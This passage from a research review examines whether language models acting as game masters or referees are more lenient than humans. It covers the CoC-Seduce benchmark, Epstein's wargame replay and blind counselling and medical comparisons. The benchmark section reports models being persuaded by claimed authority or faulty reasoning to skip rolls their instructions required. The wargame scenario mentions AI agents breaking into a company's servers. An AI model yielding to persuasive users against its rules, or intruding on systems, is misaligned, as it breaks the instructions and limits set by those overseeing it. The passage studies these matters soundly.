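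The podcast Adventure AI shows this kind of intervention informally. A human Dungeon Master makes adventures with the help of an AI called Alex, which also appears as a character. *Co-Creativity at the Table* (2026) analyses how the people and the AI work together in the show. Alex often proposed ideas that didn't fit the rules or would have unbalanced the game, and the Dungeon Master and players remarked that its items and characters were "overpowered". The Dungeon Master once limited an item's use to keep the game balanced, and also edited the AI's output or asked for something different.

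Limiting a powerful item can make a game more dangerous, since a thief with a flying cloak is unlikely to fall into a gorge. This gives some support to the idea that people correct models towards more danger. But the podcast analysis groups interventions by type and doesn't measure whether they made consequences harsher or milder. The Dungeon Master was also performing for an audience, so listeners are more likely to hear about a ridiculous item than about a draft that needed no changes.

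A study could measure whether edits make outcomes more or less severe by saving each draft alongside the version that players received. Blind raters would score the severity of both, and the researcher would subtract the draft's score from the final score. For example, if the draft has the thief catch the ledge (severity 1) and the game master changes this to a fall and a lost pack (severity 3), the edit adds 2 points.

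Drafts that the game master leaves alone have to count as a change of zero. If, in ten turns, the game master makes two replies harsher by 2 points each, makes one milder by 1 point and accepts the other seven, the average change is 3/10, or 0.3 points. Averaging only the three edited replies would give 1 point and greatly exaggerate the disagreement. When a game master rejects a draft and asks for another, as the Dungeon Master in the podcast sometimes did, the log should keep the rejected draft too. Otherwise the mildest replies might be lost before anyone rates them.

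Editing probably understates how far people and models differ. A game master who would have broken the thief's leg might accept a lost pack because it is already in the draft and the players are waiting. To estimate this effect, the researcher could have other game masters reply to some of the same turns without seeing a draft. The researcher could also include unlabeled drafts by human game masters. If the editors made those harsher by the same amount, the edits would reflect a habit of making anyone's draft harsher, and the model's drafts would be no softer than a person's.

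## Rulings on risky actions checked against human Keepers in Call of Cthulhu

The agent in Sakellaridis's thesis let a player win over the kobolds' leader without a roll, but nobody had established whether the scene required one. CoC-Seduce, a test of language models as Keepers in Call of Cthulhu, avoids this problem because human Keepers confirmed in advance which actions need a roll. In *Seduced by the Narrative* (2026), Chen, Shen and colleagues used it to measure how often a persuasive player could talk 22 models out of asking for a roll. The models never see a dice result, so the test doesn't measure how severe they would make the consequences of a failed roll.

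### One action, four phrasings

In Call of Cthulhu, a player rolls a number from 1 to 100 and succeeds if it is no higher than the character's skill, so a character with a Jump skill of 40 has a 40 per cent chance of clearing a gap. Chaosium's *The Game System*, a rules summary from the game's publisher, reserves these rolls for dramatic situations, such as running down a rubble-strewn corridor with monsters behind, but not walking down a well-lit hallway. Finding a cab normally needs no roll, but it might if the character has to find one before a suspect's car drives out of sight.

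Each sample in CoC-Seduce starts with a "scenario truth", a short description of the scene that the model must treat as fact. In one, set in ancient China, rain has made a magistrate's roof tiles slick, and a wide gap above a rocky courtyard separates the character from a teahouse balcony. The player announces the jump in one of four ways:

- **Neutral:** the character takes a running start and tries to jump across.
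- **Claimed authority:** the character is an imperial scout, used to rooftop chases, who can easily clear the gap.
- **Faulty reasoning:** the rain creates surface tension on the tiles, so planting both feet at 45 degrees will propel the character twice as far.
- **Omitted risk:** "I successfully run and leap across the gap to the balcony."

The roof is equally slippery each time, so the correct ruling is always to ask for a Jump roll. The model receives the scenario truth, the player's statement and the setting. It is instructed to call for a roll only when an action carries meaningful risk or difficulty, to let routine actions succeed and to let impossible ones fail. It then states whether a roll is needed, names the skill and gives a reason in at most 30 words.

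If the model lets the character land on the balcony without a roll, it makes a false pass, which means granting success without a roll that the rules require. The opposite error is a false check, which means demanding a roll for an action that should succeed automatically. For example, if the tiles were dry and the character only had to step over a narrow gutter, asking for a Jump roll would be a false check.

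GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, three of the tested models, wrote the samples. Each model wrote six risky scenarios for each of 16 skills in each of four settings: a 1920s city, a modern city, the wilderness and ancient China. Each also wrote two routine scenarios per setting for each of the eight physical and investigative skills. Each scenario has four phrasings, which gives 4,608 risky samples and 768 routine ones, or 5,376 in total.

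Human Keepers then reviewed all the samples and corrected some. A second Keeper checked every sample independently, and a third checked a random tenth. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the Keepers disagreed, which would have shown how clear the distinction between risky and routine actions was.

### How often the models skipped the roll

On average, the models made false passes on 9.26 per cent of the risky samples and false checks on 0.08 per cent of the routine ones. The false-pass rate depended strongly on how the player phrased the action.

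| Phrasing | Mean false-pass rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.63% | 0.09% | 12.41% |
| Omitted risk | 6.78% | 1.39% | 16.23% |
| Claimed authority | 9.58% | 0.87% | 25.61% |
| Faulty reasoning | 17.05% | 3.04% | 43.14% |

Some models ruled almost perfectly when the player described an action neutrally, but made many more errors when the player added faulty reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Instruct skipped the roll in only 1 of 1,152 neutral samples, but in 250 of the 1,152 samples that described the same actions with faulty reasoning. For GPT-5.4, the number rose from 96 to 497. The scenes were identical, so the difference must come from the player's words.

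The neutral phrasing makes this conclusion possible. Berlaimont and colleagues tried eleven kinds of persuasion on their checking models, but none was a plain request, so their results don't show how often the models would have allowed the action without persuasion.

Chen and colleagues also calculate an overall failure rate, which combines the two errors across all 5,376 samples. It ranges from 2.47 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 18.17 per cent for GPT-5.4, and newer models were not reliably stricter. The overall rates are a little lower than the false-pass rates because they include the routine samples, on which the models made almost no errors.

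| Developer | Overall failure rate, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 15.35%, GPT-5 14.34%, GPT-5.4 18.17%, GPT-5.5 7.18% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.39%, Sonnet 4.6 4.80%, Sonnet 5 3.11% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.65%, Gemini 3 Flash 4.67%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 6.49% |
| DeepSeek | R1 16.48%, V3.2 2.47%, V4-Pro 10.57% |

Each model ruled on each sample only once, so run-to-run noise could explain some of the smaller differences, such as the one between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5. Noise is much less likely to explain the drop from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

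Chen and colleagues also report that the two models they class as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were no stricter than the rest. DeepSeek-R1 was the most permissive DeepSeek model, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B failed more often than the standard one. But the classification is doubtful, because they class GPT-5 and Qwen3.7-Max as standard models even though these averaged 16 and 23 seconds to give a very short answer, longer than DeepSeek-R1's 14 seconds. Slow servers could explain the delay, but these models may also have been reasoning before they answered.

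### Do the models lean towards leniency?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are systematically lenient, because nearly all of their errors favoured the player. The published rates work out to about 9,400 false passes and 14 false checks across the 22 models.

However, the two errors didn't have equal chances to appear, mainly because the routine scenarios were easier to judge. The instructions for writing them required scenes with no obstacle, adversary or hazard, so none should come close to the line between routine and risky. The risky scenarios only had to imply some risk or difficulty, which leaves room for borderline cases. The smaller number of routine samples matters less, since 768 are enough to reveal a false-check rate of a few per cent.

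The phrasings also only push models toward skipping a roll. In the routine samples, the player claims expertise or invents physics to justify an action that anyone could perform, which gives the model no reason to ask for a roll. A fair counterpart would be a player who makes a safe action sound dangerous, such as creeping down Chaosium's well-lit hallway with a pounding heart and a drawn revolver. If models demanded needless rolls there as often as they skip necessary ones elsewhere, their weakness would be following the player's tone rather than leniency.

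Some of the false passes may be harsh rulings. Under the models' instructions, impossible actions fail without a roll, but the answer records only that no roll is needed. A model could judge the leap powered by surface tension impossible and send the character into the courtyard, and the test would count this as granting success. This is most likely in the faulty-reasoning samples, where the player's method often makes no sense. The models' 30-word explanations could show how often it happened, but Chen and colleagues don't report a breakdown.

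The false-pass rate also depends on which model wrote the samples. The models made false passes on 17.00 per cent of the samples by Gemini 3.5 Flash but 2.11 per cent of those by GPT-5.4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6's samples in between. Even with neutral phrasing, the rates were 6.71 per cent for Gemini's samples and 0.34 per cent for GPT's. Each model invented its own scenes and arguments, so Gemini's arguments could be more persuasive, its scenes could be closer to the border between a pass and a fail, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers could have all three models write arguments for the same scenes.

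If GPT-5.4 had written every sample, the average false-pass rate would have been about 2 per cent instead of 9.26. The average therefore reflects this mix of samples and doesn't predict how often a model would skip a roll in an ordinary game. The writer affected the rate far more than the setting did, with false passes averaging 10.44 per cent in ancient China and between 8.41 and 9.36 per cent elsewhere. After adjusting for the strength of each writer's samples, Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that models were more easily persuaded by text from their own developer's model.

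Real players may argue differently from all three writers. Claude's faulty arguments averaged about 62 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 26 for GPT's, and Claude favoured terms such as "biomechanically". A player at a table is more likely to say that the gap doesn't look that wide, although Chen and colleagues describe the four styles as phrasings that players naturally use. Arguments collected from recorded games would make the test more realistic.

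### Why correct answers are not a human baseline

The Keepers who reviewed CoC-Seduce decided the correct rulings, but no separate group of Keepers ruled on the persuasive statements under the same conditions as the models, so the human false-pass rate is unknown. The average model breaks the rules hundreds of times, but it would still be stricter than Keepers if they would skip the roll in 20 per cent of the risky samples. It would be more lenient if they would skip it in only 2 per cent.

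People often disagree with a test's official answers. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) took 30 questions from each of nine established AI benchmarks and collected answers from 117 people. On average, these answers matched the official ones 69.7 per cent of the time. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they matched only 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

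That experiment used paid online participants and mostly subjective topics, such as irony, dark humour and moral judgement. Experienced Keepers applying a written rule would probably agree with the official answers more often. But the rule still requires them to judge whether a risk is "meaningful", and Keepers have reasons to be generous that aren't reflected in an answer key. For example, DM David advises granting automatic success on easy tasks, and a Keeper might also skip a roll to keep a tired group moving.

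Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which includes making similar errors. CoC-Seduce measures accuracy. A study of whether models are softer than human Keepers must also measure the Keepers' errors, because a model that skips rolls about as often as they do, and in the same scenes, isn't softer.

Recorded games contain real rulings by Keepers, but the existing collection, *Tachikuma* (Liang, Zhu and Yang, 2023), omits the ones needed here. It contains 1,003 excerpts, averaging 32 turns each, from the records of 95 games on a Chinese forum, including Call of Cthulhu games. A model reads an excerpt and predicts which characters the game master will ask to roll and for which skills. GPT-4, the better of the two models tested, scored 58 out of 100 for naming the characters and 20 for naming both the characters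 and the skills.

Every excerpt leads up to a roll that the game master requested, so the collection can't show how often game masters let a risky action succeed without one. A researcher could look for such cases in the full records, but the game masters compiled those records after play and may have edited some of the exchanges in which a player talked them out of a roll.

### Adding a group of Keepers

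Collecting new rulings would be more reliable. The researcher would recruit Keepers who hadn't helped build the test and give them the same instructions, scenes and statements as the models. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends both steps, along with showing the items in random order and running a small pilot to check that participants understand the task.

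No Keeper should see the same scene twice. A Keeper who has already asked for a roll on the slippery roof would recognize the roof when the imperial scout appears and probably give the same answer. The researcher can avoid this by dividing 40 Keepers into four groups of ten and giving each group a different phrasing of each scene. With 60 risky scenes, 20 from each of the three writers, every Keeper rules on 15 scenes in each phrasing, which produces 600 human rulings per phrasing.

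If the true false-pass rate for a phrasing were 10 per cent, 600 independent rulings would estimate it to within about 2.4 percentage points. The real margin would be wider because rulings by the same Keeper, or on the same scene, tend to be similar. The study could still detect a large difference, such as a false-pass rate for faulty reasoning of 5 per cent among humans and 17 per cent among the models.

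The Keepers would also rule on 60 routine scenes, including some borderline ones and some that a player makes sound dangerous. At half a minute per ruling, all 120 scenes would take an hour. Cowley and colleagues warn that fatigue can lower human performance but not a model's, so the Keepers should have breaks. The models would need to rule on the same 120 scenes, because rates from the full set of 5,376 samples would reflect a different mix of scenes.

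Keepers and models also need the same information about the character. At a real table, a Keeper who hears that the character is an imperial scout can check the character sheet to see whether the Jump skill is 20 or 80. The models received only the scene, the setting and the player's claim. The researcher could give the sheet to both groups or to neither, but giving it only to the Keepers would make people look harder to fool than the models.

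The most useful comparison would be how much each group's false-pass rate rises between the neutral phrasing and the faulty reasoning. The models' average rate rose by 13.4 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that some errors under neutral phrasing come from ambiguous scenes or labels, but comparing the increases would largely remove that problem because the scenes stay the same. If the Keepers' rate rose by 3 points, the models would be easier to persuade than people, whereas a rise of 13 points would mean that phrasing affects both groups about equally.

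Keepers given the same strict instructions as the models would not show how they usually rule. A second group could be given the same scenes and asked to rule as they would in their own games. If Keepers skipped 3 per cent of the required rolls under strict instructions and the second group skipped 15 per cent, a model that skipped 9 per cent would be laxer than Keepers told to follow the written rule but stricter than those ruling as they usually do.

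The published results should describe the Keepers as carefully as the models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions. It also calls for reports without a human baseline to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible. A comparison looks feasible here, since the task takes seconds and needs only people who know how to run the game.

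### Social skills

CoC-Seduce leaves out social skills such as Persuade, Fast Talk and Intimidate. Chen and colleagues explain that human Keepers handle these differently depending on the non-player character's personality and the story's pace. Excluding them makes sense because the test allows only one correct answer per scene.

Social scenes are too important to leave out of a study of softening, though. Much of the game is conversation, and a model that tends to agree with its user might be especially generous when a player tries to talk a guard into opening a gate. The exchange with the kobolds' leader was a scene of this kind.

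These scenes can be used to compare a model with human Keepers because the comparison doesn't require a correct answer. Suppose seven of ten Keepers require a Persuade roll at the gate and three let the guard agree without one. If a model requires the roll in only one of ten runs, it is more lenient than the group, even though some Keepers also skipped it. If it requires the roll in seven runs, it matches them. Ten rulings on each side of a single scene would be weak evidence, so the study would need many such scenes to show a consistent difference.

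## Replaying the same moves and dice before different referees in a wargame

The Call of Cthulhu test covered only the decision to roll, so the models never had to turn a dice result into success or failure. Epstein (2026) examined that later step in *Thumb on the scale* by having different referees rule again on 378 player actions from nine finished games of a wargame, using the original dice. The referees were a set of fixed rules, two language models and a panel of four models. The results show how much a ruling depends on the referee and how often a model contradicts its own earlier ruling. They can't show whether models are more lenient than people, because no human referees took part.

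### Rule-bound and free referees

Wargamers have argued for about 150 years over how much freedom a referee should have. In the game that the Prussian army adopted in 1824, an umpire rolled dice and worked out losses from the rules. By the 1870s, some officers complained that the rules were slow and hard to learn, and that they stopped umpires from using their expertise. In 1876, General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the rules and letting the umpire decide everything.

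Military referees still use both approaches. Rigid adjudication follows fixed procedures, while free adjudication relies on professional judgement. The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* compares the first to chess and the second to judging an art show. Rigid rules reduce the referee's bias but can limit flexibility. Dungeons & Dragons is closest to a semirigid method, which combines rules with judgement.

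A referee's freedom gives them a lot of influence. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that referees are the dominant players in a wargame, although designers treat them as impartial controllers. If so, a study should examine the referee's choices as closely as the players'.

### One action and one roll

Epstein's exercise covers the aftermath of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, act over six one-month turns. A fixed script supplies every action, the player's stated chance of success, the arguments for and against the action, and its effects if it succeeds. The nine games pair each of three standards of evidence with each of three sets of dice, and each game contains 42 actions.

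For each action, the referee sets a difficulty and a modifier, which work like the target and the bonus in a Dungeons & Dragons roll. The rulebook calculates the difficulty from the player's own estimate:

difficulty = round((100 − stated chance in per cent) / 5) + 1

The modifier is the number of arguments for the action minus the number against, limited to between −3 and 3, plus any adjustment for resources.

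In Epstein's example, a player gives an action a 60 per cent chance of success, so the difficulty is 40/5 + 1 = 9. A twenty-sided die shows 9 or more on 12 of its faces, or 60 per cent of the time. The rulebook adds a modifier of 2, raising the chance to 70 per cent. The die shows 10, the total is 12 and the action succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, ruled freely on the same action, it set the difficulty at 12 and added no modifier. That made the chance 45 per cent, and the same roll of 10 failed.

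Epstein compared four ways of refereeing:

| Method | How the referee reaches a ruling |
|---|---|
| Rulebook | The formula decides, with no judgement |
| Adjusted rulebook | A model starts from the formula, adjusts it within limits and gives a reason |
| Free judgement | A model sets both numbers itself and treats the player's odds as one more claim |
| Panel | Four models rule separately with the free-judgement instructions, and the median of their odds decides |

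Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 each refereed alone under the two middle methods. The panel added DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6.

Under the rulebook, the referee bases an action's difficulty on the player's own estimate of how likely it is to work, so real players could easily cheat by overstating the odds. The models relied on that estimate less. A correlation of −1 between the stated odds and the difficulty would mean that the referee simply followed the player's estimate. The correlation was −0.93 for Gemini and −0.60 for Opus with the adjusted rulebook, and −0.31 and −0.14 with free judgement. These results don't show whether the models would resist a player who exaggerates, because Epstein never changed an action's stated odds while keeping the rest of the action the same. The four phrasings in the Call of Cthulhu test are better suited to that question.

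### Why the replay keeps the story fixed

If each referee had run whole games for Epstein to compare their endings, the stories would soon have diverged, as they did for the injured and the healthy thief. A different outcome on turn five could then have come from the referees' standards or from events that followed a ruling on turn two. Running more games would have measured the combined effect more precisely but wouldn't have separated the two causes.

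When the game history and dice rolls are the same, any difference in outcome must come from the referee. That difference may still be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Because the script stays the same whatever the referee decides, a replay can't measure effects that build up over a game. In an ordinary game, a thief who gets away unhurt from one gorge might try a wider one, and a referee who is slightly generous every turn could leave the character far richer and healthier by the end. Easy early successes could also lead players into fights they couldn't win, which would offset the referee's leniency.

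The history in Epstein's replay wasn't identical for every referee either, because each model also saw its own earlier rulings from the same game. A model that had ruled against a player several times might let the next action succeed to be fair, which would look like a difference in its general standards. A study of softening could avoid this by showing every game master the original rulings.

Epstein estimated how changed rulings would have affected the exercise's published findings. The script fixed the effects of each success in advance, so a program could apply them to the new rulings and recalculate what happened. The program first passed a required check by reproducing all nine original games from their logs.

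How well a finding held up depended heavily on how many rulings it involved. In all nine original games, the players adopted a condition on releasing future AI agents. This finding rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every referee's first run. The finding that a new generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work rested on only 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and all nine under the panel. When Epstein had the same models referee again, the number of games in which it held changed in all four cases tested.

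A character's death in a role-playing game resembles the second finding because it can depend on one or two rolls, so counting deaths in a few campaigns would be a poor way to compare how severe game masters are.

### Similar totals, different winners

Under the rulebook, 271 of the 378 actions succeeded. The model referees allowed between 251 and 287. Epstein reports how many outcomes each referee changed and the net effect on the total, which together give the number of actions that gained or lost a success:

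| Referee | Successes | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 271 | – | – |
| Adjusted rulebook, Gemini | 279 | 13 | 5 |
| Adjusted rulebook, Opus | 265 | 7 | 13 |
| Adjusted rulebook, Opus in an agent session | 258 | 3 | 16 |
| Free judgement, Gemini | 251 | 12 | 32 |
| Free judgement, Opus | 287 | 27 | 11 |
| Free judgement, Opus in an agent session | 280 | 28 | 19 |
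| Panel | 279 | 24 | 16 |

In an agent session, the model runs inside a program with its own instructions and tools. The results in the other rows came from plain requests. The row for Opus with free judgement and a plain request shows the rulings Opus made as a panel member.

The panel changed 40 outcomes, about one in nine, but the total number of successes rose by only 8 because 24 changes helped players and 16 hurt them. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the panel and the rulebook were almost the same referee. The replay can find the changed outcomes because it matches each outcome with another ruling on the same action, as the paired difference *D* does for severity.

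Which model was more generous depended on the method. On the plain requests, Opus gave actions an average chance of success of 71.4 per cent with the adjusted rulebook and 77.0 per cent with free judgement, while Gemini gave 75.3 and 67.2 per cent. Gemini was therefore more generous with the adjusted rulebook and Opus with free judgement, so the result of a study using only one method would have depended on which method it used. Epstein concludes that neither the method nor the choice of model changed average generosity much, which is true when each factor is averaged over the other. Together, the two models averaged about 73 per cent with the adjusted rulebook and 72 per cent with free judgement, because their opposite changes nearly cancelled out.

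The gap under free judgement is also too large to dismiss. Opus allowed 36 more successes than Gemini, almost a tenth of all the actions. They disagreed on 66 outcomes, so 51 favoured the player under Opus and 15 under Gemini. If human game masters and a model differed by this much, players would probably notice. However, Epstein gives no uncertainty range for these totals, and the same action texts recur across the nine games, so one unusual judgement could count several times.

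Comparing difficulties alone would have made the panel look misleadingly soft, since its average difficulty was 5.91, against 9.29 for the rulebook. The rulebook usually adds a bonus, while the panel's rulings contain no modifier. Once Epstein combined difficulty and modifier into a chance of success, the panel averaged 75.4 per cent and the rulebook 74.3. Similarly, one Dungeons & Dragons game master might set a target of 10 and impose Disadvantage for heavy armour, while another sets a target of 15 without Disadvantage. With the thief's bonus of 3, the chances of success are 49 and 45 per cent.

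Epstein learned while building the panel that difficulties can be misleading without their modifiers. In one case, the four models set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12, which looked like a serious disagreement. With their modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6, the chances of success were 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent, so the difficulties of 11 and 17 gave the action the same chance.

### How often a referee disagrees with itself

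Some outcomes changed for reasons unrelated to a referee's standards. To measure this noise floor, Epstein had Opus and Gemini rule again on the same actions and dice, and calculated the share of outcomes that changed.

| Model | Adjusted rulebook | Free judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Unsurprisingly, both models varied less between runs when they started from a number in the rulebook. Opus changed about 60 of 378 outcomes from one run to another when it judged freely, compared with about 11 when it started from the rulebook. Neither model varied more with the rulebook in any game. The repeat runs took place six weeks after the first, and Epstein couldn't fix the exact versions of the models, so unannounced updates may account for part of the difference between runs.

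To know whether two referees really disagree about individual outcomes, we have to compare their disagreement with this noise. Two identical referees with a noise floor of 15 per cent would still disagree on about 15 per cent of outcomes. When the referees have different floors, Epstein uses the average. With free judgement, Opus and Gemini disagreed on 17.5 per cent of outcomes, 2.8 points above their average floor of 14.7 per cent. With the adjusted rulebook, their disagreement was 3.3 points above the floor. Nine games are too few to be confident that either difference is real.

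This test is useful for individual outcomes but surprisingly insensitive to softening. Suppose that one referee lets an action succeed with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, and that their runs are independent. They disagree with probability *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. Each referee's own floor is 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), and subtracting the average of the two floors leaves

(*p* + *q* − 2*pq*) − (*p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*²) = (*p* − *q*)²

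A referee who allows an action 60 per cent of the time is noticeably softer than one who allows it 50 per cent of the time, but this gap raises their disagreement above the noise by only 0.1², or 1 percentage point. Opus and Gemini could therefore differ by 36 successes while their disagreements barely exceeded the noise. To detect softening, a study should test whether the disagreements favour the player on average, rather than only count them.

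Noise still limits that test. In a study with 60 scenes, a 14.7 per cent rate of random changes would alter about nine outcomes. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt the player, the total would typically move by about three successes, or 5 percentage points, even if the referees applied the same standards. A gap of that size from a single run therefore isn't convincing evidence that their standards differ. Running each model many times on every scene would shrink this error, but the choice of scenes would still add uncertainty.

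Other experiments, on different tasks, also found that models' judgements vary between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two good answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. Epstein's measure is stricter because it counts disagreements between pairs of runs, and two runs would disagree about 23 per cent of the time on a question where 13.6 per cent of verdicts go against the majority. Yagubyan needed an average of 11 repeats for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95 per cent of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable of three models on one benchmark gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3 per cent of cases.

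A model's stated confidence doesn't seem to be a substitute for repeat runs. Epstein's panel members could report uncertainty, but none did in 1,511 rulings. The amount of disagreement within the panel was also almost uncorrelated with whether the panel departed from the rulebook (correlation 0.02).

Human referees can also judge the same event differently on a second viewing. Leese, Kolstad and colleagues (2025), in *High tackle headache*, had 48 rugby referees watch 18 clips of tackles, three of which were repeats. When referees saw a clip again, they gave the same verdict on whether the tackle was high 91.2 per cent of the time. Different referees agreed with each other 78.1 per cent of the time. With only three repeats, the first figure is a rough estimate, and some referees may have remembered their earlier answers. Even so, it would be unfair to run a model twenty times and treat a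 game master's single ruling as that person's settled view. A study should have its game masters rule again on a few scenes, preferably weeks later.

Repetition makes a measurement more precise without making it correct. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models that graded each answer three times. The model that gave the same score more often agreed less with human ratings. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) give the example of a butcher who weighs a steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale and gets a precise but wrong answer. A model that always spares the thief would have a noise floor of zero, and only a comparison with human game masters would show that it was lenient.

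### Putting human referees into the replay

Every referee gave the actions a better chance of success than the players' own average estimate of 58.5 per cent. To test whether the models are lenient, Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' rulings. Earlier wargame studies compared models with expert human players but didn't vary the referee.

Much of that generosity comes from the rules of the exercise. The difficulty formula alone reproduces the players' odds, so the modifiers must account for almost all of the gap between those odds and the rulebook's average of 74.3 per cent. The players' arguments for their actions usually outnumber those against, and each extra argument adds 5 percentage points, up to 15. The scripted players may also have underestimated their chances. A model that allows more successes than the players predicted therefore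 isn't necessarily lenient, and human referees might do the same.

An audit of 40 actions could detect a large difference but would probably miss a moderate one. If the wargamers and a model disagreed on 15 per cent of outcomes, the audit would contain six disagreements. Even if the model's outcome favoured the player in five of them, a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Comparing the odds each referee set would use more of the information. With free judgement, Opus and Gemini gave the same action odds that differed by about 20 percentage points on average. If human and model odds varied by a similar amount, the average gap could be estimated to within roughly 8 points from 40 actions, and to within 3 points from all 378.

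The wargamers would need the same freedom as the models. If people ruled freely while a model had to start from the rulebook, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the referee from the effect of the method, and the method can reverse which of Opus and Gemini looks more generous. The wargamers and models should also have the same information. Epstein's models received the scenario, the action, the players' resources and their own earlier rulings, which is less than a human umpire would normally know.

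Referees given identical instructions can still use their discretion differently. Epstein told both models to start from the rulebook and adjust it where the argument warranted. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9 per cent of its rulings, and Opus in 16.4 per cent. Human referees may differ from both. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes experiments by the law professor Eric Posner and collaborators, in which human judges and AI models ruled on the same war crimes case. A sympathetic defendant slightly swayed the human judges but not the models, which followed the law. If game masters behave like those judges, human ones might be more likely to spare a likeable thief. But a courtroom rewards following rules more than a game does, and models may rule differently when their instructions ask for an entertaining story.

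Epstein also has a stake in the results. The Long Game Project, the consultancy Epstein founded, made the exercise and could profit from wider use of these refereeing methods. Other researchers can request the rulings to check the counts, but the software that runs the games isn't public.

Adding human referees to this replay still wouldn't test how severe they make the consequences of failure. Epstein's referees decided only whether an action succeeded, and the script had already fixed the effects of success. None of them had to invent a consequence for failure, so the replay can't show whether a referee who sets a fair target for the thief's jump would then reduce the harm from a fall.

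## Blind comparisons of human and model replies in counselling, medicine and text games

Outside role-playing games, researchers have had people and models answer the same written message, then asked raters to judge the replies without knowing who wrote them. The experiment that came closest to testing for softening used messages from people in distress.

### Playing down trouble on Reddit

Almajed and ALdayel (2026), in *Incongruent Positivity*, collected 745 Reddit posts, each with one human reply. They classed the 379 posts from forums about stress and grief as severe concerns, and the 366 from forums about dating and general advice as mild ones. They classified posts by forum alone, so some "mild" posts may describe worse problems than some "severe" ones. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model from Meta, then answered the same posts.

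Two trained annotators labelled every reply without knowing who wrote it. A dismissive reply implies that the poster is overreacting. A minimizing reply plays down the poster's feelings with generic or oversimplified advice, such as telling a burned-out student that everyone goes through this. An unrealistic reply offers impractical or idealistic solutions, such as promising someone who has failed a test three times that self-belief will fix everything.

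| Label | Severe, person | Severe, model | Mild, person | Mild, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 7.0% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| Minimizing | 26.8% | 33.0% | 56.8% | 19.4% |
| Unrealistic | 2.1% | 0.5% | 20.0% | 1.1% |
| None of these | 64.2% | 51.0% | 11.2% | 76.1% |

In Almajed and ALdayel's study, the model was more often dismissive and minimizing than people were when concerns were severe, but only about two of its 379 replies were unrealistic, compared with about eight of the human replies. When concerns were mild, people did worse on every label. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that models are more prone to unrealistic positivity, particularly when the stakes are high. The paper's discussion assigns some of these figures to the wrong groups, but its chart and significance tests are consistent with each other.

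Across all 745 posts, about 62 per cent of human replies and 37 per cent of the model's received at least one of the three labels. These combined figures make the model look better, even though it did worse with severe concerns. A study of softening should therefore report high-stakes scenes separately.

The evidence about severe concerns is also weaker than the evidence about mild ones. With 379 replies on each side, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one for dismissive replies, but it could explain the gap for minimizing replies. The annotators also agreed much less about severe concerns. Cohen's kappa, which measures rater agreement from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was about 0.9 for mild concerns and about 0.3 for severe ones.

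The annotators also chose which reply in each pair offered more emotional relief. For severe concerns, they chose the person's reply in 50.1 per cent of pairs and the model's in 33.8 per cent. For mild concerns, they chose the person's in 1.6 per cent and the model's in 65.8 per cent.

Minimizing is the closest thing to softening that anyone has measured in humans and models answering the same messages. Both make trouble seem smaller. But the poster's trouble has already happened and no reply can change it, whereas a game master who writes that the thief is unhurt makes it true. A game master's tone also doesn't have to match the events. The narration can be kind when the thief breaks a leg, or grim when the thief lands safely.

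The two tasks also have different purposes. A stranger answering a grieving person should usually offer comfort, while a game master may want the player to worry. Llama 3.2 1B is much weaker than the models people now use to run games, so its replies are weak evidence of how those models would reply.

### Longer replies in medicine and therapy

Almajed and ALdayel don't report how long the replies were, which matters because models often write more than people do. The difference was large in an early medical study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly drew 195 questions that doctors had answered on a Reddit forum. They put each question to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and removed phrases that revealed the reply came from a chatbot. Three health professionals from a team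 of five compared each pair of replies.

The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6 per cent of the 585 evaluations. On five-point scales, ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy and 4.13 for quality, compared with 2.15 and 3.26 for the doctors' replies. But ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52.

To see how much length mattered, Ayers and colleagues looked separately at the doctors' longer replies. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT in 78.6 per cent of all comparisons, 71.4 per cent of those with doctors' replies above the median length, and 62.0 per cent of those with the longest quarter of doctors' replies.

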